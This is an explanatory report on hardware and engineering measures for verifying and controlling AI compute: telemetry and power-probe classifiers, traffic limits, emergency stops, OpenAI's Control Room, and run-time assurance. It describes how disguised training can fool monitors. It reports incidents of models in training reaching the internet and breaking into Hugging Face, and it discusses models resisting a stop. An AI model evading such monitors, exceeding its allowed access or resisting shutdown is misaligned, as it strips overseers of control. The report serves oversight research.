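Covering every connection is harder because an AI server usually has several network cards, and a limit on one leaves the others open. NVIDIA has announced BlueField Astra for its Vera Rubin servers, in which a DPU controls all network traffic to and from a server for the first time. It is designed to let cloud companies keep their customers' traffic apart. The DPU could also enforce an interconnect limit, but the cloud company would control the settings, so a verifier would need a way to confirm them or share control of them.

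Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* extends the idea to a whole data center. The operator would divide its machines into "pods" just large enough to serve a model of a given size. For a model with 6 trillion parameters, a pod could be one rack of 72 chips. A device at the edge of each pod would limit traffic in each direction to an average of 1 Gbit/s over a minute.

This cap is 125 times looser than the one in the four-chip experiment because a full rack serves far more users. Lucid estimates that a pod at full capacity would receive at most 6 MB/s of text, or 30 to 60 MB/s if many requests contained images, so the cap should never slow an honest operator's traffic. Sending a full set of DeepSeek-R1's gradients out of the pod would still take about three hours, compared with 10 seconds for a whole training step in the earlier example.

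Training would also be harder because a router that both sides had agreed on would assign users' requests to pods at random, and the pods could not contact one another directly. Each pod would also have too little memory to train a much larger model, since training takes roughly 6 to 10 times as much memory as inference. Lucid estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would need at least 350 times as much chip time as usual, and more likely 1,000 to 10,000 times. At 350 times, a training run that normally takes 32,000 chips three months would take them almost 90 years.

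Nobody has tested these figures. Lucid produced them with an AI research tool and has not yet built the system, but plans to try a version in its adversarial testbed. The penalty depends directly on the cap, so raising the cap to 10 Gbit/s would make training ten times easier. Lucid acknowledges that its design gives weaker assurance against new training methods and against models smaller than today's largest. The gap for smaller models will grow if developers keep getting more capability from less compute.

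Unlike recomputation, the design doesn't require exact reruns or give the verifier access to weights or conversations. Each side could put its own limiter in series on the same cable, so neither would have to trust the other's device. But the operator would have to use each pod only for inference. If a chatbot needed to search the web or run a program, a computer outside the pod would have to do it and send back the result as a new request. Inspectors would also have to check the servers for undeclared wireless equipment, and the cabling would need cameras, enclosures and spot checks to protect it.

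### Readings from the chip's own counters

A verifier can also infer the type of work from measurements without altering the traffic, which researchers call workload classification. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures in a cooperative setting. They used the cluster's power consumption and network traffic, and each machine's processor and memory activity. In April 2026, Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against owners who disguise their work, and that accuracy falls when a developer spreads training over several cloud companies.

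Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reported a test of this kind in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and the data passing between the chip and the rest of the server. Taking each reading once a second did not measurably slow the chip. More detailed profiling tools can make a job take more than ten times as long, so they are impractical to leave running in a working data center.

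Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier was a random forest, in which 400 decision trees each apply yes-or-no tests to the readings and then vote. Using 30 seconds of readings at a time, it separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. It missed about 1 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work as training.

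When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the classifier's training data, it still classified ordinary work on that model with over 99 percent accuracy. It did much worse when trained on only one GPU model, especially a consumer one. A regulator would therefore need recordings from a wide range of chips, but might not need new recordings from every data center.

They attribute much of the difference to energy. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same text. A developer can spread this energy use over time but can't avoid it. The comparison is less helpful to a verifier who doesn't know how much text the chip processed, because inference on three times as much text would use a similar amount of energy.

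Rahman and Tajdari then disguised training in 20 ways over five rounds, improving the classifier after each round. The final version averaged 92.2 percent accuracy on disguises it had not seen before. Accuracy was only 43 percent on the hardest disguise, which they designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. Training spread over several chips in one server was much easier to identify, with at least 99.6 percent accuracy. This result matters more for large models because they are always trained on more than one chip.

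All these results assume that the readings are genuine. A customer renting a cloud computer can't easily change what the cloud company's software reads, but the machine's owner can. Rahman and Tajdari list three things that hardware engineers would have to supply: a protected path for reading the counters, a hardware key that signs each set of readings so that nobody can substitute old ones, and secure boot for the monitoring software. An owner with a laboratory could attack every version of these built so far, as the record of attestation shows.

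*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores what a verifier could learn when neither the server nor the chip is trustworthy. Its approach uses how long computations take and how the chip's memory behaves to give statistical signs that a GPU is really working, without relying on the manufacturer's counters or firmware.

### A probe around the power cable

An instrument outside the chip doesn't rely on the owner's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a Rogowski coil around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 that Amodo hosted. A Rogowski coil is a loop of wire that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current without touching the circuit. They measured the current 10 million times a second in five-second recordings.

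They made 930 recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 open language models and 25 other conditions, such as sorting numbers, copying memory and doing nothing. Another random forest classified the recordings as training, inference or non-AI work. It was right 97 percent of the time on language models absent from its training data. Labeling every recording as training would have been right 55 percent of the time.

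The most distinctive sign of training comes at the end of each step, when the chip updates the weights, a stage that inference lacks. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit this stage, so the chip briefly draws less power.

A slower instrument would also work. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one sample in 256, or about 38,000 a second, accuracy fell slightly, to about 95 percent. This would matter in a large installation, where probes on 100,000 chips would produce a trillion readings a second at the original rate but about 4 billion at the lower one.

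Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested each disguise with a classifier that had learned from the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises, and between 48 and 88 percent under the fourth. Adding a special rule raised the fourth result to at least 98 percent, but they wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so the improvement is little evidence of how well the system would detect training under a new one. In the examples they timed, the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, which a determined state might accept.

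A busy chatbot's language model reads each user's text and then writes its answer one token at a time, but Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings covered only the reading stage. That stage resembles training more closely than the writing stage does, which may have made the test harder. The test did not measure how often the classifier would mistake the writing stage for something else.

### The building's electricity meter

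Most data centers already have a power meter for the whole building, which is easier to install than a probe on every chip. Ansari considers power monitoring ready for rough detection, such as finding a large cluster and estimating how much computing it could do. Infrared images taken from a distance could also reveal undeclared data centers by their heat.

A building's total power is a much weaker indicator of what the chips are doing. Training BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari, or an average of 150 kilowatts. That is 0.15 percent of the load in a 100-megawatt data center, and a change in the weather could change the power used for cooling by more. Ten thousand 700-watt chips would draw 7 megawatts, which is much easier to detect, but a climate simulation on the same chips could draw a similar amount.

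When Ansari surveyed the field, no published study had measured how often power-based detection mistakes other work for training. The later work on counters and current probes begins to measure this for single chips and servers, but not for a building's meter, where the signals from thousands of chips, fans and pumps add together. A regulator who fined a company based on such a meter could not tell a court how often the method was wrong.

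### From one server to 100,000 chips

Even a classifier with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms when training is rare. If 1,000 of a data center's 100,000 chips were secretly training a model, a classifier with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates would flag 989 of them. It would also flag about 3,000 of the other 99,000 chips, so about three out of four alarms would be false. In their own tests, a much smaller share of alarms was false because more than half of the runs were training.

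The verifier could wait for repeated alarms before acting, since a large training run occupies many chips for weeks. Waiting would help filter out random errors, but if the classifier confuses a particular scientific program with training, it will probably do so on every chip that runs the program, for as long as it runs. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the threshold is adjustable, and that a regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms than a cloud company that doesn't want to accuse its customers.

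Traffic measurements have a similar problem. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used four chips and models that fit on one or two of them, whereas a commercial chatbot may run on dozens of chips across many servers. They also left out weather simulation and the experiments that take up much of an AI company's computing. They think the 100,000-fold gap is large enough to persist on better hardware, which is plausible, but they list testing this as the next step. Some legitimate form of inference might also produce far more traffic than the forms they tested, and this is the greater uncertainty.

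The small tests are weakest as evidence about owners who do not cooperate. In each test, the researchers chose both the disguises and the detector, and they owned or rented equipment that nobody had altered. A state could spend years looking for a disguise the researchers did not think of. Combining traffic, power and counter readings should make such a disguise harder to find, and Lucid's testbed could provide the first evidence of how much harder.

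### Sensors, network devices and new training methods

Instrumentation engineers would have to turn a laboratory probe into something that gives the same result on thousands of machines. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier doesn't use the absolute strength of the signal, so small calibration differences should have little effect on its results. But their probe can't measure a steady current, and a verifier who wants to estimate total energy or computation would need another, carefully calibrated sensor. Engineers would also have to find out how the readings change with temperature, the age of the power supply and the current in neighboring cables.

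Embedded systems engineers also need to protect the sensor from the chip's owner. The sensor should timestamp and sign each reading, and its signing key should be kept in a tamper-responding case. The installation needs protection too, because a signature proves only which sensor made the reading. Someone who moved the clamp to another chip's cable would get genuine, correctly signed readings of the wrong chip. Gargiulo and Kulp expect such probes to require physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

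Network hardware engineers have to find every connection in a server, including the management ports that technicians use, and make sure the limiter covers them all. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that monitoring traffic to the millisecond would probably require a custom system, and that synchronizing the clocks of many machines would be a project in itself. The limiter also has to fail safely. If it blocks all traffic when it breaks, customers lose their service, and if it lets everything through, there is no limit until somebody notices.

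Machine-learning researchers would have to choose which signals the instruments should detect and update that choice as methods change. They know which kinds of inference need unusual amounts of traffic and what a reinforcement learning run looks like on a power trace. They are also the people most likely to make the instruments obsolete, because companies have good commercial reasons to develop training methods that need less communication. If such methods made 125 MB/s enough to train a large model, a limiter that enforced that cap perfectly would no longer prevent the training.

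## Emergency stops and hard limits on running AI systems

The probes, counters and taps described so far monitor AI chips but don't stop them. An off switch in the silicon would stop a chip when its license ran out, perhaps days after the trouble started. If a running model starts attacking another company's computers, or moves a robot toward a person, somebody has to stop it much sooner.

Control engineers have long had to work with controllers too complex to check completely. They add a separate safety channel with its own sensors, wiring and switch, rather than trying to prove that the controller never makes a mistake. This channel can only limit or stop the machine, and the main controller can't overrule it. Because the safety channel does so little, engineers can examine nearly every way it might fail.

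### How a stamping press stops

A stamping press shapes car doors by driving a heavy ram onto sheet metal, and an industrial computer controls each stroke. In the press's safe state, the condition in which it can't hurt anyone, the ram is stationary, the drive is disconnected, and the brake is on.

Several devices can put the press into this state. The emergency stop is a red button wired to relays that disconnect the drive, whatever the computer commands. An interlock, which blocks an action until some condition holds, prevents a stroke while the guard is open. A watchdog timer is a counter that the computer must reset every fraction of a second. If the program freezes, the counter runs out and the press stops. Springs push the brake on and air pressure holds it off, so a power cut or a burst hose also stops the ram.

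Stopping still takes time. Many presses have a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a stop when a hand breaks one of them. Safety engineers commonly assume that a hand moves at 2 meters a second. If the curtain and the brake together need 0.2 seconds, then

2 m/s × 0.2 s = 0.4 m

and the curtain has to be at least 40 centimeters from the ram. The same multiplication gives the amount of data that can leave a data center before a stop takes effect.

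### How reliable a stop has to be

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control equipment working correctly. The main international standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels. For a stop needed at most about once a year, each level sets a range for the probability that the stop fails when needed.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
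| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Engineers choose the level based on the risk. Suppose a machine would seriously injure someone once a year without protection, and its owner and regulator will accept one such injury in 5,000 years. The stop must then fail no more than once in 5,000 uses, which requires level 3.

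A stop that nobody uses can be broken for months without anyone noticing, so its reliability also depends on how often technicians test it. If hidden faults occur at rate λ and tests are T apart, the average chance that the stop is broken when needed is roughly λT/2. With one hidden fault every ten years, yearly testing makes that chance 5 percent, which is level 1. Monthly testing reduces it to about 0.4 percent, which is level 2, with no change to the equipment.

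California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order on September 18, 2026 telling state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable AI models and to check regularly that it works, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026).

The formula covers parts that wear out. To prevent design mistakes, which the formula doesn't cover, the standard prescribes how engineers specify, review and test a system. Software doesn't wear out, so a software stop fails mostly through design mistakes, and any update can introduce a new one.

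### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Models now train without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs in which research models produce output, including training, evaluation and data processing. The system stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

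凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how OpenAI stops a training job. Monitoring models inspect the reasoning and actions of the model in training. When they find a problem, they either raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. This can take up to 35 seconds because the engine uses a cache (a temporary store) of recent permissions instead of checking with Control Room every time. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate.

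If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engines reject all the requests it governs until it is working again, much as the press's spring-loaded brake works. A fault in Control Room can therefore halt all of OpenAI's frontier research at once, which is expensive but doesn't interrupt service to customers. The public products have a separate shutdown arrangement.

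Control Room follows the control engineer's principle only in part. The permission check is simple, but the monitors that decide when to use it are AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference compute of the jobs it covers. The check is also less independent than a press's emergency stop, because the engine that produces the output also enforces the refusal. A fully separate channel would cut the power or the network connection without relying on that engine.

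### What is known about testing

OpenAI has published more about testing the boundaries around its models than about testing the emergency stop. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, reports that OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the boundaries of the offline environment and describes what they found. The 35-second figure for Control Room comes from OpenAI itself, and press reports of it mention no outside test, number of trial stops or failure rate.

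To be 95 percent confident that a stop fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers would need about 3,000 successful stops in a row. Since Control Room handles individual jobs, OpenAI could run these tests on small jobs without interrupting its main work. But they would provide little evidence about whether Control Room could stop thousands of jobs at once.

An incident on September 20, 2026, seven weeks before the reports about Control Room, reveals more about the whole chain. According to Stan, an alert went off about 12 minutes after a model in training first reached an outside service, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause a job after the most serious kind of alert if they couldn't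 rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If that rule covered this alert, the stop came about two hours late.

The total response time is the time it takes to notice a problem, decide what to do, and stop the model. Control Room shortens only the stopping time. With the same alert and the same three-minute acknowledgment, a perfect 35-second stop would still have left the model running for more than 15 minutes. Automatic pausing can remove the human delay, but then every false alarm interrupts a training run, so engineers have to decide which alerts are reliable enough to trigger a pause without human approval.

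### Limits on outgoing data

If someone copies a model's weights, the harm is harder to reverse than a few minutes of bad behavior, because they can run the model elsewhere, beyond the reach of any emergency stop. Since the weights are large files, a developer can slow the copying by limiting how fast data leave the computers that store them.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on how fast data can leave its systems, among more than 100 new security controls introduced around the release of its model Claude Opus 4. A thief who sends data out slowly needs a long time to copy everything, and sending it quickly causes a jump in traffic that security systems can detect and block.

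Limiting the transfer rate protects a model's weights by making them take longer to copy. If the weights take up 1 terabyte, copying them takes 1,000 seconds at 1 gigabyte a second and a million seconds at 1 megabyte a second.

| Outgoing limit | Time to copy 1 TB | Data sent in 35 seconds | Data sent in 2.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s | about 17 minutes | 35 GB | 9 TB |
| 1 MB/s | about 11.6 days | 35 MB | 9 GB |

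With the looser limit, 35 GB would get out during a 35-second delay. That is only 3.5 percent of the large model, but it could hold all of a smaller one with 17 billion weights at 2 bytes each. A response as slow as the one in September would come far too late. With the tighter limit, the same slow response would let out less than 1 percent of the large model. Unlike a fast stop alone, a strict data limit therefore gives staff time to notice and think.

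Some computers legitimately need to send a lot of data. The 256 chatbot chips in Cankaya's estimate, for example, send out 96 megabytes a second. A limit just above that would let a terabyte out in under three hours. A training cluster has no customers to answer, so its limit can be much lower. Interconnect limits involve the same arithmetic, but they are meant to prevent training rather than theft.

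Anthropic called its limits preliminary and experimental, and did not give a rate. It expects the limits will eventually be low enough that an attacker who has taken over much of its network would still find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. To set the limits, its engineers had to find out how data were leaving its systems, which also helped them detect intruders. Anthropic says it may one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

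The limits don't prevent every kind of theft. Anthropic's safeguards at this level are meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not states that target the company specifically. A thief who carries away a storage drive never uses the network, so physical security and access controls have to prevent that. Anthropic requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights, and the permission expires automatically. A data limit also can't protect small secrets, because at 1 megabyte a second, a one-kilobyte password file leaves in a thousandth of a second.

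### When a machine has to keep moving

AI models also control physical machines, and for many of these a simple stop button isn't enough. For example, a drone falls if its motors are cut. Run-time assurance lets a complex, untrusted controller operate such a machine within safe limits. It adds a simple backup controller that engineers have verified and a monitor that switches between the two controllers.

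Take a warehouse robot driven by a neural network. Ten times a second, the network proposes a speed and direction. The monitor calculates whether the backup controller, which only brakes in a straight line, could still stop the robot before it hit anything. If so, the robot carries out the network's command. If not, the backup controller takes over. The distance it needs is

distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

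where v is the speed, t is the reaction time and a is the braking power. At 2 meters a second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 2 meters per second squared, the robot needs 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 meters. The monitor therefore has to hand over before the nearest obstacle is 1.2 meters away.

The method is attractive for AI mainly because the engineers don't have to understand the neural network. Their proof covers any command the network might give, so the company can retrain the network every week without repeating the proof.

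The proof depends on assumptions about the world. If water on the floor halves the braking power, the robot needs 2.2 meters and hits the wall. Engineers could assume a wet floor at all times, but then the monitor would keep interrupting the robot in narrow aisles where it was safe. The monitor also can't help when someone steps out from behind a shelf one meter ahead. The usual answer is a lower speed limit near people, since halving the speed reduces the braking part of the stopping distance to a quarter.

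The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have used this idea since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the AI. A system on the aircraft compares its predicted flight path with a terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes over, rolls it upright and pulls up. It performs the same maneuver whatever caused the dive. The system has saved several pilots, including one who had lost consciousness.

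### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA planned to extend mathematical guarantees of this kind to advanced AI through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million program started by Dalrymple, who also originated the guarantee processor. The 2024 plan was to show AI working under such guarantees in safety-critical industries, and so persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper".

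The program has since changed direction. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives two reasons in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026: AI advanced faster than expected, and international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. According to the plan, ARIA moved £18 million from training specialized AI models to building general verification tools. The first applications will be in cybersecurity. ARIA also canceled a planned second round of projects on machines and other physical systems, but the first-round projects will finish.

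The results so far therefore help little in judging run-time assurance. ARIA's most prominently featured project concerns pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 specialists, built mathematical models of the supply process and identified promising uses. This is useful groundwork, but it doesn't test whether a monitor can take over from an AI controller in time. As evidence that verification works in practice, ARIA (2025) cites HACMS, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA, which showed a decade ago that formally verified software can be meaningfully secure.

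Two parts of the new plan could still help control engineers. One is AI that searches for safety certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. For the robot, the certificate is the distance to the wall minus the distance needed to stop. As long as the monitor keeps this number above zero, the robot can't hit the wall. But nobody can write such a formula by hand for a power grid controlled by a neural network, so Ammann wants AI to search for it and a small, trusted piece of software to check the result. The other part is run-time monitoring that compares sensor readings with the mathematical model's predictions. In the warehouse, it could detect the robot braking more weakly than expected before the wet floor caused an accident. The program ends in late 2027.

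### A working stop and a willing model

People sometimes use "kill switch" to refer to two separate problems. The first is whether the machine halts when someone gives the order, whatever the model is outputting at that moment. Engineers can test this with any model, or with a dummy program in its place. The second is whether the model is disposed to accept a stop rather than resist it or work around it. This is an alignment problem that depends on what the model learned in training, and relays and watchdog timers don't affect it.

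In its August account, OpenAI treats alignment and security measures as separate safeguards. Alignment makes harmful actions less likely, and security measures limit what a model can reach. Control Room likewise withdraws the permission that the model's next output depends on, rather than asking the model to stop.

Even a perfectly cooperative model keeps running if the stop order never reaches the right machines. A good stop is also less useful when the model isn't aligned, because someone has to notice the problem first, and stopping the model doesn't undo what it has already done, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Hardware engineers can make the stop quick and reliable, but reducing the need for it takes alignment work.

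### A safe state for a service people rely on

A press with its ram at rest harms nobody, though the factory loses some production. A stopped chatbot also does no harm itself, but the people and companies using it may not be safe without it. On December 11, 2024, a faulty internal change made all of OpenAI's services slow or unavailable for more than four hours, even though engineers worked to restore them as quickly as they could. A deliberate emergency stop might last for days, and by the time one happens, some customers may have put the model into hospital software or factory controls.

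The state in which a task stops also matters. Machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power at once and bringing a machine to a controlled halt before cutting it. An immediate stop is right for a model that is attacking another computer, because a controlled stop would give a dangerous model more time to act. But if a model is halfway through moving a company's records to a new database, an immediate stop might leave both copies unusable. Engineers can choose the type of stop for a press in advance because they know all its movements, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose AI agent might be doing when it is told to stop.

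A press also has one power supply, but large models run in data centers around the world, which are built so that no single failure takes the service down. A company may not control all the data centers its model runs in. Stan notes that experts therefore doubt one switch would be enough. The proposed laws also differ on who would hold the switch. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system, while the AI Emergency Button Act would leave the switch with the companies.

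Restarting a stopped system can also be dangerous. OpenAI describes a case in which a protective circuit breaker had paused some of the software that assigns computers to models, while other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the breaker was released, all the changes took effect at once and removed several inference engines from service, causing a disruption of about 30 minutes. The rules for presses address the same danger by requiring a separate command from an operator to start the ram after the red button is released.

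Partial stops avoid some of these problems. After its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one. The operator of a public service could also turn off its riskiest functions first and keep it answering simple questions, but would have to know beforehand which functions customers can do without.

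### Relays, test stops and alarm thresholds

Functional-safety engineers would start with a hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong, how quickly harm would follow and what state would be safe. From this they can set a time limit and a reliability target for each stop. They are also used to writing safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls these an "aspirational north star", because new abilities in AI models make rigorous ones harder to write than in aviation or nuclear power. The stop itself is more conventional, and its parts and failure modes are known, so a safety case for it could make sense long before one for the model does.

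Embedded systems engineers would build the devices that act without the main software: watchdog timers, relays on the power supply, and network switches that block traffic when they lose contact with a controller. Power engineers have to make sure thousands of chips can shut down together without damaging the building's electrical equipment. Network engineers would set the data limits and look for forgotten connections that bypass them. Test engineers would stop real jobs on a schedule, including at inconvenient times, and measure the delay from the first sign of trouble to the last output.

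Machine-learning researchers have to build the monitors that trigger an emergency stop, because a relay can't distinguish a model doing security research from one carrying out an attack. They and the safety engineers would need to set the alarm threshold together. A press operator tolerates a light curtain that trips when a sleeve brushes it, because the press is running again within a minute. A false alarm that ends a training run on thousands of chips costs far more, and after several of them staff will be tempted to delay the next stop.

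## Who can do this work and what holds it up

The devices described so far range from power meters, which most data centers already have, to off switches inside chips, which have been proposed but not built. In April 2026, Ansari sorted 20 such mechanisms by how close they are to use. Seven are for monitoring, six for verifying claims and seven for enforcing rules.

### Twenty mechanisms at four stages

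Ansari gathered the hardware proposals in the governance literature from 2022 to 2026, merged those that overlapped, and compared them with engineering research on chip security and supply chains. Ansari adapted the ratings from technology readiness levels, which engineers use to score a technology from 1 (a first idea) to 9 (a proven system). Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

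| Rating | Meaning | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable (7–9) | Working prototypes or products exist | 8 | Cloud billing records, power meters, inspections, export controls |
| Near-term (4–6) | Needs engineering but no basic research | 7 | Chip registers, location checks by software |
| Requires R&D (2–3) | Plausible, but no working prototype | 8 | Usage meters in the chip, guarantee processors, off switches |
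| Speculative (1) | No clear way to build it | 3 | Training runs that start only if several states sign |

The entries total 26 because six mechanisms have two ratings. Workload classification, for example, is deployable when the owner cooperates but only near-term when the owner disguises the work.

Most of the deployable entries are administrative. A national regulator can order a cloud company to hand over its billing records, but a treaty between rivals needs evidence that doesn't come from the party under inspection. Ansari lists six core items for a treaty: usage meters in the chip, proof of training, guarantee processors, off switches, physical inspections, and controls on the chip supply chain. (For a proof of training, the developer saves copies of the weights during training, and a verifier later repeats short stretches to check that one copy leads to the next.) The first four all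 require R&D. Ansari advises governments to fund that research first, because a law that relies on a device that doesn't exist yet can't be enforced.

These ratings are one author's reading of published work. Ansari did not poll experts and acknowledges that chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have gone further in secret. The boundaries between levels are also rough, as the survey's text gives two levels to three more mechanisms than its summary table does. Ansari's April rating of software location checks as near-term already looks too low, because Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is in use.

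The list also omits network taps, the main alternative to devices in or around the chip. The finding that treaty tools are the least mature is therefore well supported for those devices, but Ansari did not test it for network taps.

### How long new chips take to spread

CNAS estimated in 2024 that development would take 18 months to four years. Adding the four years that Ansari allows for the new chips to spread gives five and a half to eight years, which Ansari rounds to "6 to 8+". Most of the difficulty in development is in making the hardware reveal or resist tampering.

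Eighteen months is optimistic, because a new AI chip design can take at least two years to reach full production, according to a Fortune (2024) article about the chip startup Fractile. A security team would probably have to join a chip project already under way to finish in that time.

The four years depend on how fast data centers fill with new chips, because nobody can add a circuit to an old one. Ansari doesn't specify what share of the world's chips would be enough. If every new chip had the mechanism and owners retired none of the old ones, the old chips would hold one-sixteenth of total computing capacity after four years if capacity doubled each year, and almost half if it grew by 20 percent a year. Even one-sixteenth could be enough for a large secret training run if a single state held most of it.

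Governments can require new circuits only while a few companies in allied countries make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari expects that period to end around 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one. On these timelines, a project that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035, which is too late in the pessimistic scenario but in time in the optimistic one. Both dates depend on guesses about Chinese chipmaking and new training methods, so they are better evidence that delay is risky than that any particular year is the last chance.

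Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a commentary on the CNAS estimates, says basic firmware versions would be quicker, taking only months, but would lack strong security. It also cuts about a year from the estimated time for the most secure version because companies such as TamperSec and Earendil have already started, though its author is "quite uncertain" about this.

### About 15 engineers

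*The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, an August 2026 article by the head of Amodo (writing as tomsmilton), estimates that only about 15 engineers in the world work full-time on AI verification. They work across fewer than a dozen projects, at most two of which have more than five full-time staff. The article puts total spending so far below £15 million and says it may be as low as £5 million. Its author has an open interest, since the article asks the British government to fund work that Amodo does for a living. The estimate covers only research meant to support international agreements, so it leaves out the Nvidia staff who develop Fleet Intelligence.

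Even so, 15 engineers are few for the task. Petrie and Aarne's estimates for the guarantee processor, its enclosure and its software add up to between 42 and 88 person-years, which would take all 15 roughly three to six years if they worked on nothing else.

Amodo, based in Sheffield, is one of the main builders. It has doubled every year since its founding in 2023 and aims to do so again in 2026, although verification is only one of its lines of work. On its open application page, *AI Verification*, Amodo invites firmware, electrical, software and machine-learning engineers, governance researchers and technical writers to apply. A separate advertisement, *Firmware Engineer*, is open to everyone from new graduates to principal engineers. Lucid Computing, the other company with a substantial public program, is preparing the European testbed but gives no staff numbers or budget in its plan.

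The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosts the new Hardware AI Governance Lab, which aims to turn governance ideas into hardware designs and early prototypes. The lab lists 16 people, but 13 are affiliates, so it is probably much smaller than the list suggests. The list includes Petrie, who designed the off switches and guarantee processors, and Cankaya, who thinks rival states should stop looking for a chip they can both trust. The lab expects to publish its first design in late 2026. MIRI's technical governance team, which released Cankaya's plan for network taps, mostly contributes system designs that other engineers can criticize or build.

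Chip design companies employ far more engineers than all these groups combined. CNAS expected the companies to do the large majority of research on on-chip mechanisms, because the mechanisms have to go into products they sell.

Private donors have paid for some of the outside work. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, now closed, offered $2 million to $10 million in total for prototypes, enclosures, attack testing and workshops. It also raised the possibility of a dedicated organization that would produce working guarantee processors within two to three years. For the organization's founding team, Longview wanted people from industry who had designed, manufactured and secured complex hardware.

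### Closed chips, few attackers and small clusters

Outsiders can't change the most important parts of an AI chip. Longview describes an early prototype of a location check that does its signing outside the GPU, so it depends on trusting the server's ordinary processor. Moving the signing into the GPU would remove that weakness but would be difficult without Nvidia's help. Longview expected that the big chipmakers might eventually design and make the final mechanisms, so it asked applicants to explain how their results would reach industry. An outside team can sell a finished part to a chipmaker, prove that an idea works, answer a specific research question or write the protocols that the device will follow.

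Testing is further behind than building. According to Lucid Computing, Amodo's field review, the *Verification SitRep*, grades four parts of recomputation, apart from the algorithms, as "not on track": the security of the servers that repeat the work, the reporting of results, assurance that workers have installed the taps correctly, and physical security and audits. Attack testing of recomputation has not started. Amodo is a leading participant in the field it is grading, but these grades are unfavorable.

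In 2024, CNAS proposed a public prize for finding flaws in existing AI chips. Longview later offered to fund permanent attack teams, vetted competitions or contests open to anyone. Surviving a weak attack is very little evidence that a device is secure, and according to tomsmilton, proper tests need people with experience of nation-state-level attack and defense. Most such people work for governments or their contractors, which is one reason tomsmilton wants Britain's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre to work together.

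The systems being tested are also small. Amodo's recomputation pilot uses one rack and Lucid's testbed will have 16 GPUs, while Longview wanted mechanisms that could work on tens or hundreds of thousands. Some problems appear only at that scale. A fault that affects each chip once in ten years would occur once or twice a year among 16 chips but about 27 times a day among 100,000, and inspectors would have to distinguish each one from cheating. tomsmilton suggests using Britain's publicly supported data centers for larger experiments. Britain set a precedent in 1988 and 1990 by holding mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to find out whether a state could prove compliance without revealing secrets.

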